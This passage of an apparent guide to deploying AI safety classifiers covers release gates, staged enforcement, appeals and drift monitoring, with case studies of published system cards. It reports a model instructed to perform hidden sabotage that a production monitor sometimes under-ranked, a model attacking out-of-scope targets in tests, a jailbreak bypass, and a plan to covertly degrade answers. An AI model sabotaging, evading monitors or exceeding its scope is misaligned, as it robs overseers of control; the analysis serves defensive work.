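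The count of 26 clean days also depends on which flags it includes. Wu's log of the detector's failures also covers a separate check for repeated links, which raised false alarms on July 6 and July 9, during the shadow window. The count apparently included only verdicts based on the five rules. A gate should state which alerts it covers, because a user who gets a false alarm won't care which component raised it.

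### What a quiet period can prove

A classifier that detects nothing would have met all three of Wu's criteria, because it would have raised no false alarms, the window would have been clean, and the language model would have cost nothing. Wu defends the second criterion by arguing that a detector with no flags adds no noise, that one setting reverses the switch, and that waiting forever for a correct detection is also a bias. That argument is reasonable for a detector that only alerts people, as long as nobody relaxes another check because of it.

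The limits of a quiet period follow from a short calculation. Suppose harmful items arrive at an average rate of λ a day, the classifier's recall is r, and the period lasts n days. If the items arrive independently, the chance of no correct flag is

e^(−λrn)

The probability of n days without a catch falls to 5% when λr is about 3/n, where λ is the average number of harmful items per day and r is the fraction the classifier catches. After 12 days without a catch, the operator can be 95% confident that the classifier would catch fewer than one harmful item every four days on average. But this limits only the product of λ and r, so it can't show whether harmful items are rare or the classifier is missing them.

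The table shows the chance of seeing no correct flags, for 12 days and for the full 68 days of Wu's new mode.

| Harmful items | Recall 90%, 12 days | Recall 90%, 68 days | Recall 0%, any period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One in 100 days | 90% | 54% | 100% |
| One in 10 days | 34% | 0.2% | 100% |
| One a day | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% | 100% |

The last column never falls below 100%, so silence is at best neutral and is never evidence that the classifier works. If the operator has good reason to think that harmful items turn up about every ten days, 68 days of silence are strong evidence that the classifier misses most of them.

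A quiet period does provide some evidence about false alarms. After 26 days with no false flags, the 95% upper limit is a false alarm on about 11% of days. Wu's 68 later days would lower the limit to about 4% if the detector had stayed the same, but Wu added a sixth rule on August 18.

To learn about detection, the operator has to test the system on harmful examples. Wu tested the fixed rules on stored examples. They caught all six texts from known incidents, and when Wu disabled the rule meant for each text, the text got through. This shows that the rules work on the incidents they came from. They caught none of four harmful texts of kinds for which Wu had written no rule. Four examples are too few to measure recall, which could still be as high as 53% for such texts. But it is likely to be low, because the language model reads a text only after a rule fires and so cannot catch a new kind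 of failure that the rules miss.

Live traffic also needs planted examples, because they test whether a verdict has its intended consequence. If Wu had planted a text with an obvious error code on July 26, the unchanged quality score would have exposed the fault without an audit. The gate record above therefore requires 20 planted requests.

Wu later found other checks in the same system that raised no alarms because they were broken. One scan for leaked passwords reported "no leaks" both when it found nothing and when it failed to run. An alert for the loss of the language model searched the logs for a phrase the program never wrote. Its automated test still passed because the test supplied the phrase.

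### What developers publish

Large developers publish much more about their models than about the release gates for their classifiers. The table compares three documents: Anthropic's ASL-3 report from May 2025, which is now mainly of historical interest, and two OpenAI system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

| | Anthropic, ASL-3 report | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
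|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated beforehand | A qualitative standard; no numerical gate | No numerical gate for the monitor | A limit on further loss of monitorability, with no number |
| False positives | A target, value not published | No rate for the monitor | Real alerts at the highest severity have all been false |
| Recall | 64.6% to 100% blocked, depending on the test | No figure for the monitor | A strict test monitor caught nearly all sabotage; the production monitor sometimes ranked it too low |
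| Outside testing | Outside partners and a bug bounty, mostly on earlier or candidate versions | Two companies tested the model | Several organizations tested the model, some with safeguards on |
| Reversal conditions | Corrective action within 30 days; no fixed response | None for the monitor | New evidence of alignment needed beyond the limit |

Anthropic explained in the ASL-3 report that it had set no numerical target for robustness because there are no solid statistics on the risk of AI helping someone build a weapon. Without them, the company could not calculate how many attacks its safeguards had to stop. It committed instead to identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them.

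The argument is sound for the overall risk, but the classifier can still have numeric targets. Anthropic had a target false-positive rate for the production version but left the value out of the public report. It could also have set a minimum block rate for each test. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in a virology test. Anthropic didn't expect 100%, because both sets leave out the most dangerous questions. Without a stated minimum, readers can't tell whether 50% would have been a failure.

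The classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised requests in another test, but all 10,000 were variations on 25 biology questions, so the effective sample is much smaller.

One forecast in the report resembles a release gate. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for no more than one day in every five to ten. Someone could check this later, but if the forecast proved wrong, Anthropic said only that it would probably notice and could consider costly remedies. It also described its possible responses to other problems as examples, not commitments.

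OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor for cyberattacks, similar in design to the company's biology monitor. The second tier decides which category of threat a response belongs to and whether the user may see it. If a customer's contract prevents OpenAI from keeping data, the monitor blocks high-risk messages unless the customer has joined a program for trusted security work. For other customers, whose data it can keep, OpenAI acts against malicious users afterwards. This fits the cost rule, since later review prevents little harm if the data hasn't been kept.

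OpenAI publishes no recall, false-positive rate or numerical gate for this monitor. Its internal safety group judged the safeguards sufficient based on a longer report, which the company has not released, partly because the details could help attackers. That justifies withholding some of the evidence, but probably not an overall false-positive rate.

The card also has a small example of an unstated limit. On a set of artificial cybersecurity requests, the new model behaved safely 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% for an earlier model. OpenAI called the lower figure "still within an acceptable range" without giving the range. The drop may not matter, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI chose the range before or after the test.

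OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detailed evidence. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used a monitor to check for misbehavior. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

Those counts depend on how well the monitor detects each model's misbehavior, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than Sol's. If the monitor's recall, the share of serious misbehavior it catches, were less than half as high for Astra as for Sol, the whole difference would disappear. A gap that large seems unlikely to explain everything, since Astra also did better in tests where OpenAI could check the outcome directly. Still, a drop in flags is weaker evidence of good behavior when the monitor's recall may have dropped too.

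OpenAI tested recall by telling Astra to carry out hidden sabotage. Astra almost never evaded a strict monitor that was built for the test and could see everything the model did. The production monitor did less well and sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority, which alerts the security team immediately. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It gives no number for the limit, though it plans to publish more about its approach.

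Outside tests often measure something other than what the release decision depends on. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 simulated cybersecurity tasks, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. These results are important evidence about the model, but they don't show how many of the attacks OpenAI's monitor would have caught.

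OpenAI also warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Error rates from an earlier model would not show how often this happens with Astra, because OpenAI's *path to astra* explains that the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. For GPT-5.6, for example, it added classifiers that read a model's activations. Developers would therefore have to publish a new gate record with each launch.

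### Outside standards

Two outside standards bear on what the record should contain, although neither sets a maximum error rate.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. The Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, collect evidence about them, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify why all this is enough. Anthropic's ASL-3 report follows a similar order. The principles are voluntary guidance on the misuse of advanced models. An operator can use them as an outline for a gate record but has to add its own limits, including limits on false blocks.

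The European Union's Digital Services Act is binding, but it covers online intermediaries such as hosting services and social networks. Three of its duties matter for an enforcing classifier:

- Intermediaries must report on their content moderation at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools.
- Hosting services must give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content as illegal or against their terms, and must say whether they used automated means.
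- Online platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and may not leave the answer to software alone.

Small companies are exempt from the reporting and complaint duties unless they run one of the very large platforms. The Act clearly covers a classifier that removes posts from a social network, but it is less settled whether it covers one that blocks an answer in a private conversation with a chatbot, because the Act is mainly about content that users store or share.

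An operator outside the Act's scope can still borrow from it. For example, the gate can require a working complaint channel before enforcement starts. The error rate in an annual report is less useful for a gate because it appears after the classifier has been enforcing for months and may average over several versions.

### The dispute over numerical gates

Supporters of numerical gates want to prevent the excuses described at the start of this section, and the GPT-5.4 Thinking card illustrates why. Two tests of whether a monitor can understand the model's reasoning gave much worse results than before. OpenAI's staff read the errors, concluded that flaws in the tests probably explained much of the decline, and decided to drop both tests from future cards until they had fixed them. They may well be right, but a team that investigates only its bad results will tend to find flaws only in those.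 OpenAI was more even-handed in the Astra card, where it also examined some improved scores and concluded that they didn't reflect real progress.

A gate can also keep excessive caution from delaying a good classifier. Wu had seen useful defenses stay in shadow mode indefinitely because nobody was willing to switch them on. A written condition sets a point at which the team has to decide whether to enforce.

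Critics reply that a team will work on whatever the gate measures, and some errors are much easier to measure than others. The invented service can measure its false-positive rate on half an hour of traffic, but its miss rate is estimated from 103 harmful examples that may not resemble next month's attacks. The record shows both rates as percentages with confidence limits. A team under pressure could make the classifier lenient enough to pass the false-positive test, and the classifier could still catch the old examples while missing new ones.

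The release gate blocks any change that stops the detector from catching a known incident, but it sets no minimum for catching new kinds of failure. Wu worried that a minimum would push someone to reclassify the hard cases. Without one, the result was still reported accurately as zero out of four, but the detector could advance with no demonstrated ability to catch anything new.

The limit itself can also be arbitrary. Bowen and colleagues illustrated their proposal with a limit of 60% accuracy on questions about dangerous chemistry, and acknowledged that they had not based it on a risk assessment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, which is below that limit but would have exceeded a limit of 50%.

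These objections apply mostly to gates that consist only of numbers, or whose numbers have no stated reason. An operator can derive the false-positive limit from the cost rule, as the invented service did, so that anyone who disagrees has to dispute a cost rather than a preference. The operator should still set a minimum detection rate on known examples, because a classifier that fails on known attacks shouldn't be used for enforcement, however well it does otherwise. Passing that minimum is weaker evidence that the classifier is ready. Red-teaming and a named person's written judgment are better ways to assess how it handles new attacks, and the operator should require that judgment before anyone reads the false-positive results.

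## Turning enforcement on in steps

A classifier that has just passed its release gate has never blocked a real customer's request. The operator can limit the damage from anything the tests missed by starting enforcement on a small part of the service and then expanding it. The table lists five choices in the order an operator would usually make them.

| Choice | Where to start | What this limits | What to see before widening |
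|---|---|---|---|
| Harm category | One category with severe harm and a clear definition | Mistakes in the other definitions | Reviewers agree about most of its blocks |
| Users | Staff, then ordinary accounts, then specialists | Blocks on the people most prone to false flags | The notice, fallback and appeal route all work |
| Share of traffic | 1% to 10% of accounts | The number of people a fault can reach | Complaints and cancellations close to those of other accounts |
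| Score band | The highest scores | False blocks, more than correct ones | Precision in the next band is above the break-even |
| Action | A weaker model's answer, or a pause | The cost of each false block | Evidence that the mild action lets harm through |

### How each step limits damage

Enforcement should start with a category where blocking is clearly better under the cost rule and reviewers agree on what counts as harmful. For example, requests for help with making toxic agents are a better first choice than rude language. If an operator turns on four categories at once and complaints double, it has to work out which category caused the increase.

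Staff make good first users because they can report a broken error page within minutes. Specialists should usually come last because they get a disproportionate share of the false flags. In the gate record, the laboratory accounts come last.

To enforce on a share of traffic, the operator should pick accounts at random and apply the classifier to everything they send. If it picked 10% of requests instead, someone whose request was blocked could resend it and get through nine times out of ten. Picking accounts also leaves a comparison group, so the operator can check whether people under enforcement complain or cancel more than everyone else.

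Enforcing on a small share of accounts reduces false and correct blocks by the same proportion, but enforcing only above a high score threshold mostly reduces false blocks. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 50 of the 80 correct flags scored above 0.9, but only 10 of the 198 false flags did.

| What the operator enforces first | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
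| All flags, on 10% of accounts | 8 | 20 |
| Scores above 0.9, on all accounts | 50 | 10 |
| Scores above 0.9, on 10% of accounts | 5 | 1 |

When the harm is severe, the operator should quickly extend enforcement to all accounts, using a high threshold. Enforcing on a small share of accounts for a few days first is still worthwhile, because it can expose a faulty notice or a fallback that never loads.

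A stage also has to last long enough to produce some blocks. The invented service with the gate record can expect about 240 blocks a day from ordinary accounts, of which roughly 140 would be false, at the rate in its test, and 96 correct. Enforcing on 1% of accounts would produce two or three blocks a day, which is enough to test the software but gives almost no information about how customers react. Enforcing on 10% would produce about 170 in a week.

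Enforcement should start with a mild action, such as sending flagged requests to a weaker model, because the operator knows least about the classifier's errors at the beginning. Some categories need refusals from the start, though, because a weaker model's answers could also cause harm.

### Three older systems with a monitoring mode

SELinux, a Linux security system, controls what each program may do. In permissive mode it logs forbidden actions but allows them. An administrator can leave one program permissive while SELinux enforces its rules on the rest of the machine, much as the invented service leaves its laboratory accounts advisory. The permissive log doesn't exactly predict what SELinux will block under enforcement. A program that can't open a folder under enforcement may stop there, but in permissive mode it continues, and SELinux logs an entry for every file inside.

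Websites use content security policies to tell browsers where a page may load scripts and other material from. With a report-only policy, the browser loads everything and reports the violations. A site can enforce one policy while it tests a stricter one in report-only form, so it keeps its existing protection. A classifier's operator can do the same by blocking anything that scores above 0.9 and logging anything that scores 0.7 or higher. Browsers' violation reports contain a lot of noise, for example from extensions that add their own scripts, so a site that waited for a day without reports might never enforce the policy it was testing.

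DMARC lets the owner of an email domain tell receiving mail services what to do with messages that fail a check on the sender's identity. Owners usually start with a policy of "none", which lets them collect reports without changing delivery. The reports often reveal legitimate senders that the owner forgot, such as a newsletter service. The next policy is "quarantine", which usually puts failing messages in the spam folder, and the last is "reject". Quarantine is a useful middle step because recipients can still find legitimate messages that failed the check.

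The original DMARC standard also let domain owners apply a policy to a percentage of failing messages. A later revision dropped this option because receivers applied it unreliably at values other than 0 and 100. An operator that enforces a classifier's decisions on 10% of accounts should check that the actual share is close to 10%.

### SIRF: automatic at both ends

An operator can also use the score bands to block the clearest harmful cases and release the clearest harmless ones. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. An older model flags accounts for restriction, then SIRF, a language model trained on the company's rules, reviews each flagged account and labels it Black (risky), White (benign) or Gray (borderline).

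SIRF uses the probability of the first token of its verdict as a confidence score. The system automatically escalates accounts with a very confident Black verdict and releases those with a confident White one. All other accounts, including every Gray one, stay under the older model's restrictions.

Wu and colleagues tested SIRF on 1,000 accounts, with a separate threshold for each class, strict enough for 95% precision. It found 71.3% of the Black accounts but only 19.2% of the Gray ones, and none of the eight other models did better on Gray. They conclude that an undecided class such as Gray has no useful threshold, so operators should send such cases elsewhere. However, a harmless user with a Gray verdict remains restricted, because the older model had already flagged the account.

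Automatic escalation covers about 10% of the flagged accounts. The releases correspond to about 20% of the older model's false positives. The release threshold is looser. Its precision in the tests was 85% to 90%, so 10% to 15% of the accounts above it were not White.

Xiaohongshu also uses SIRF to review frozen accounts, where wrongful penalties fell by about 70%. To check the releases, the company randomly assigned users to the new system or the old policy. Weekly activity was higher in the SIRF group by a high single-digit to low double-digit percentage. This is a rare direct measurement of how much activity a platform loses to false blocks. It doesn't show that the released users were harmless, though, since a spammer who gets an account back will also be active.

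Wu and colleagues cite compliance as their reason for withholding the absolute volumes, the business impact, the exact thresholds, the breakdown by channel and the confidence intervals, so the 70% fall could be from 10% to 3% or from 0.1% to 0.03%. They also place the Black cutoff at the 99th percentile of Black scores without explaining how escalation can then reach 10% of all flagged accounts. The cutoff may come from a different set of accounts, or many accounts may share the top score. They present this part of the paper as evidence that the system works in production, and base their numerical claims on the offline tests.

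### What a blocked user gets

A notice should tell the user that a safety system intervened, which broad category it detected, which model answered and how to appeal. It shouldn't give the score or the words that raised it, because an attacker could use them to adjust the next attempt.

Software also needs to receive this information, or it may treat a weaker model's answer as coming from the model the customer paid for. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's apps send a flagged request to another model and show the user which one. The main programming interface blocks the request by default and returns a coded reason, but developers can choose automatic fallback instead.

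Something other than the user's own words may have caused the flag. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the classifier for Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, also checks files, search results and connected tools, and that any of them can trigger a fallback. If the notice names the file, the user at least knows what to remove.

Appeals give users a remedy and the operator evidence, and the Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to offer a complaint route. But the results can mislead. Suppose one in ten of the invented service's 140 falsely blocked users appeals, along with two of the 96 correctly blocked users. Staff grant 14 of the 16 appeals, or 88%, although only about 59% of the blocks were false. These appeals also reveal only a tenth of the false blocks.

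Staff can't judge an appeal if the operator hasn't kept the request. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models, partly to identify and reduce false positives. This reduces privacy for business customers who previously had an agreement that Anthropic would keep nothing.

Professionals who regularly trigger a classifier need verified access more than they need appeals. Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5 to approved organizations as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. For approved biologists, it planned to lift only the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones, which is sensible because a biologist's credentials don't show a need to write exploits. However, the biology program was still weeks away when Fable 5 launched. Operators should open verified access before they start blocking the people who will need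 it, and keep logging verdicts on verified accounts in case someone steals an account.

### When the classifier fails

The operator also has to decide whether to let requests through when the classifier stops working, as Model Armor does, or refuse them, as Control Room does. If the invented service loses its classifier for ten minutes, about 6,900 requests arrive, of which 0.7 are harmful on average. At 50 per refusal, refusing them all comes to nearly 350,000, while letting them through causes about 1,400 in expected harm after review. Refusing would be better only if each harmful request did more than about 500,000 in harm. For dangerous categories, the best option may be to send everything to the weaker model until the classifier recovers.

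This calculation assumes that harmful requests keep arriving at the usual rate, but an attacker who notices the outage, or can cause one, will send more. If the classifier is otherwise working but times out on one very long or oddly formatted message, the sender may have caused the failure, so the operator should treat that message as flagged.

### Claude Fable 5: blocking from the first day

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on June 9, 2026 with its classifiers already enforcing, rather than starting gradually. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind, and only a handful of organizations could use it.

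The launch announcement lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user got a notice. Anthropic set the thresholds conservatively and acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests. Most biology and chemistry requests of any kind went to Opus 4.8.

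Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic published much less about false alarms. It said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but that figure is an average over all users and counts correct flags as well as false alarms.

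Users soon reported false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a fallback, though the same question later worked. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that in his first tests, requests for routine incident response and basic forensic work all went to Opus 4.8.

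The fallbacks also complicated independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that went to it. The combined pass rate was 22.0%. If that rate is a simple average over all tasks, about 15% of them fell back to Opus 4.8, roughly three times the ceiling Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions.

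### The hidden limits on AI development

Page 13 of the system card described a fourth classifier, for requests about developing advanced AI models, which the announcement didn't mention. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5's answers to such requests subtly worse without telling the user. It said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. The classifier targeted work such as pretraining pipelines and AI chip design, and Anthropic expected it to leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected.

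Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics said hidden changes would undermine academic tests of the model and make it hard to trust any Anthropic release. Late on June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It corrected the system card on June 11.

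People can't work around a block they don't know about, which is a security argument for hiding it. But a user who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately worse may rely on the mistake and has no reason to appeal, so the operator loses one of its few sources of evidence about false positives. A visible fallback avoids both problems, though it gives competitors a little more information.

### What changed after launch

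| Date in 2026 | Change | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| June 10 | Visible fallback replaces the hidden limits | No rate |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | Blocks a reported bypass in over 99% of cases; flags more harmless coding |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
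| September 1 | Fable 5.1 launches | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |

The July change followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier against the technique and accepted more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

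The August figure gives a rough idea of how many biology fallbacks were unnecessary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, such as those about virology and molecular design. If it catches as many of these as the original did, at least 85% of the old fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic now allows. Counting those as false positives, the original classifier's precision in biology was at most about 15%. That could still be far above the break-even precision for blocking requests that might help someone build a weapon capable of killing thousands of people.

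Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reports 85% fewer biology interventions in September. This appears to be the August improvement again, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Kelly notes in a blog post for Waxell, a software vendor, that the 60% figure is an average per session for Claude Code users. Kelly also describes it as 60% fewer false positives, although the interventions include correct flags.

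Fable 5.1's classifier lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps defenders who own the code. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to lack the source. Anthropic tested the classifier on sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive. It blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5's classifier did, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than Opus 5's because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

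### The dispute over strictness

Anthropic argues that good requests are hard to tell from bad ones. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so someone planning an attack can describe the work as vaccine research. A mistake could be catastrophic, so the company also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only this margin, and the attacker needs a much better one to reach dangerous material. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for all users, and that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal.

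Critics reply that such a broad classifier detects topics more than misuse. Lee's tasks were ordinary work for people who defend computer systems, yet they were sent to a weaker model, while attackers could still use other companies' products. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

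The Amazon bypass supports both sides. Anthropic says the bypass reached only the safety margin, which exists for such cases. But it also found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. So the new classifier was sending blocked requests to a model that could do much the same work, while giving programmers more false alarms. The change may have helped end the government's restrictions, but it probably prevented little direct harm.

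On the evidence, Anthropic had good reason to enforce from the first day, because advisory review could not have taken back dangerous instructions after the model had given them. Without a false-positive rate, it is harder to judge whether the margin had to be so wide. The August update shows that Anthropic could build a much narrower biology classifier within two months, but not that it could have had one ready in June. Giving verified biologists access at launch would have answered part of the criticism without weakening protection against anyone else.

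### When to step back

Before each stage begins, the operator should write down the conditions for reversing it. The plan below is for the invented service's ordinary accounts, where a weaker model answers flagged requests. It assumes that scores are distributed as in the example of 10,000 requests.

| Stage | Where the classifier enforces | Length | Expected blocks a day | Step back above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
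| 1 | Staff accounts, scores above 0.70 | 2 days | Fewer than 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 10% of ordinary accounts, scores above 0.9 | 3 days | 7 | 20 |
| 3 | All ordinary accounts, scores above 0.9 | 7 days | 67 | 200 |
| 4 | All ordinary accounts, scores above 0.70 | No end date | 240 | 1,000 |

In stages 2 to 4, the limits are about three or four times the expected number of blocks, because blocks tend to cluster and a tighter limit would trigger alerts on busy days until staff learned to ignore them. The last limit is the one in the gate record.

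Four other events should also reverse a stage:

- Staff estimate more than 500 false blocks in a day, the most that the gate's limit of 0.05% allows. On a day with 700 blocks, for example, a sample in which 75% were false would mean 525.
- One customer has at least 10 blocks in a day and they make up more than 1% of its requests.
- A blocked user gets neither an answer nor a notice.
- A planted harmful request gets through.

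A sudden rise in blocks may also mean that the classifier is working. One attacker who sends 1,000 harmful requests could reach the stage 4 limit, and an automatic return to advisory use would then let the next 1,000 through. The operator should count at most three blocks a day from each account toward the limit. When the limit is reached, the system should return to stage 3 instead of advisory use, so that the clearest cases stay blocked while someone looks into the rest.

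A planted request that gets through needs a different response. The operator plants only requests that this build flagged in testing, so a miss means something has changed or broken. Returning to advisory use means staff resume their morning review and stop relying on the block. If a morning review would be too late for a category, the operator should send all requests on that subject to the weaker model until the fault is found.

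## Checking an enforcing classifier and returning it to advisory use

While a classifier only advises, the operator can see what happened after each flag. If it flagged an agent's command as destructive and the command ran anyway, the operator can check whether any files disappeared. Once the classifier blocks commands, a flagged command never runs, so there is no outcome to show whether the block was right. Similarly, when a classifier blocks a chatbot prompt, the model doesn't write an answer, and a reviewer has to guess from the prompt how bad the answer would have been.

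Users also change what they send in response to blocking, so a classifier can look worse when it is deterring attackers. The invented service with the gate record blocks about 96 harmful and 140 harmless requests a day from ordinary accounts, a precision of 41%. If blocking discourages attackers and they send only a third as many requests, correct blocks fall to 32 and precision to 19%, even though the error rates haven't changed. Loosening the classifier in response could bring the attackers back. But correct blocks would also fall to 32 if enough attackers had found a wording that gets through. The log of blocks would look the same in both cases, so the operator needs other evidence to tell which happened.

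### Recovering the missing evidence

| Source of evidence | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review of sampled blocks | Precision | Reviewers' time |
| Appeals | Mistakes that users bother to contest | Staff time and stored requests |
| Sampling of unflagged traffic | Misses | Thousands of labels for a handful of misses |
| Letting a random share of flagged items through | What happens without the block | Harm that the operator could have prevented |

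For blind review, the operator mixes a sample of blocked items with similar items the classifier allowed, and reviewers judge each one without knowing the classifier's decision. Meta uses a related check for its removals on Facebook and Instagram but doesn't describe it as blind. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people relabel samples of the content the company acted on, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements.

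The operator can let the model finish a blocked answer without sending it, or run an agent's blocked command on a disposable copy of the system. Reviewers can then see much of what would have happened without the block, instead of judging from the question alone. Both methods also produce the material that the classifier exists to prevent, so few people should have access to it.

Reviewers should sample each kind of harm separately. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, so an overall precision figure mostly describes spam, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains. Suppose 98% of 300 million spam removals are correct, but only 70% of 8 million violence removals are. Overall precision would be about 97%, and applying that figure to the violence removals would give an estimate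 of about 220,000 mistakes instead of the actual 2.4 million.

Appeals take less work but, as the earlier example of 16 appeals showed, they come from a small and unrepresentative group. Their number also depends on how much the operator blocks, so a drop in appeals may only mean a drop in blocks. They are more useful for finding a broken category than for estimating an error rate.

Sampling by score band still works for unflagged traffic after blocking starts, because those items go through as before. But the way labelers judge items can change. When Meta trained its labelers to spot violations more accurately in 2024, its measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). An operator can separate changes in labeling from changes in the traffic by relabeling the same old sample after every change in training or guidelines.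 If labelers now find 12 harmful items where they used to find 10, the operator should divide later figures by about 1.2 before comparing them with earlier ones.

Letting some flagged items through is the only direct way to see what users do without the block, but it makes sense only where the harm is minor. Suppose a filter for insults blocks 1,000 comments a day, 600 of them correctly. Each insult let through does 2 units of harm, and each false block does 1. Releasing a random 2% lets through 12 insults and 8 harmless comments a day, which adds a net 16 units of harm. After a month, the operator can see how readers responded to 600 comments. At the invented service, releasing 2% would let through about two requests a day for help with toxic agents, at 2,000 units of harm each, which no operator should accept.

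As in the staged rollout, the operator should sample accounts rather than single requests, so that nobody can resubmit a blocked comment until it gets through.

### Changes that void the old evidence

Some changes make the evidence in the gate record obsolete, even if the record is only a week old.

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | What the operator can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | All error rates and red-teaming results | Labeled items, for a replay |
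| New threshold | Error rates at the old threshold | Stored scores and their labels |
| New protected model | Results on answers and agent actions; everything, if the classifier reads the model's activations | A text classifier's results on prompts alone |
| New users | Flag rate, precision and false-positive rate | Recall on known attacks of the same kind |

Changing the threshold takes the least work. If the operator lowers it, the classifier flags everything it did before and more, so recall can't fall, but the operator has to measure the false-positive rate again. If the operator raises it, the false-positive rate can't rise, but the operator has to redo the red-teaming because attacks that used to fail may now succeed.

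A change in who uses the service is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. A service that starts selling to universities may suddenly get thousands of chemistry questions, and the false-positive rate measured on its old customers won't predict how many of these questions the classifier wrongly blocks.

### Running a successor in shadow

The enforcing version should keep blocking while its successor runs in shadow mode. Both have to score each request before the enforcing version acts on it, or the requests it blocks will never reach the successor. If the enforcing version cuts answers off partway, the operator can let the model finish them without showing the user the rest, or compare the two verdicts only on the text before the cut.

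When only the successor flags a request, the user still gets the answer and the operator can see what follows. When only the old version flags a request, the block prevents the operator from seeing what would have followed, so reviewers should spend most of their time on these requests. Suppose that in one day the old version alone flags 90 requests, of which 2 are harmful, and the successor alone flags 50, of which 3 are harmful. Switching to the successor would free 88 harmless requests and block 47 other harmless ones, for 41 fewer false blocks. It would also stop a net one more harmful request, but that difference is far too small to show better recall, which needs a test on harmful examples.

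The comparison probably favors the successor, because attackers have adapted only to the old version. After the switch, the old version should run in shadow for a few weeks so that the operator can compare the two and switch back quickly.

### Detecting a shift in traffic

Traffic can also change without any decision by the operator. Labeling a large sample every day would reveal this but cost too much, so researchers have looked for warning signs that don't need labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that tracks the classifier's scores.

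The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set of scores from ordinary traffic. At every possible score, it calculates the share of each group at or below that score and the difference between the two shares. If 90% of the reference scores but only 55% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, the difference there is 35 percentage points. The monitor uses the largest such difference, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts and set the alarm threshold near the top of the KS values that arose by chance.

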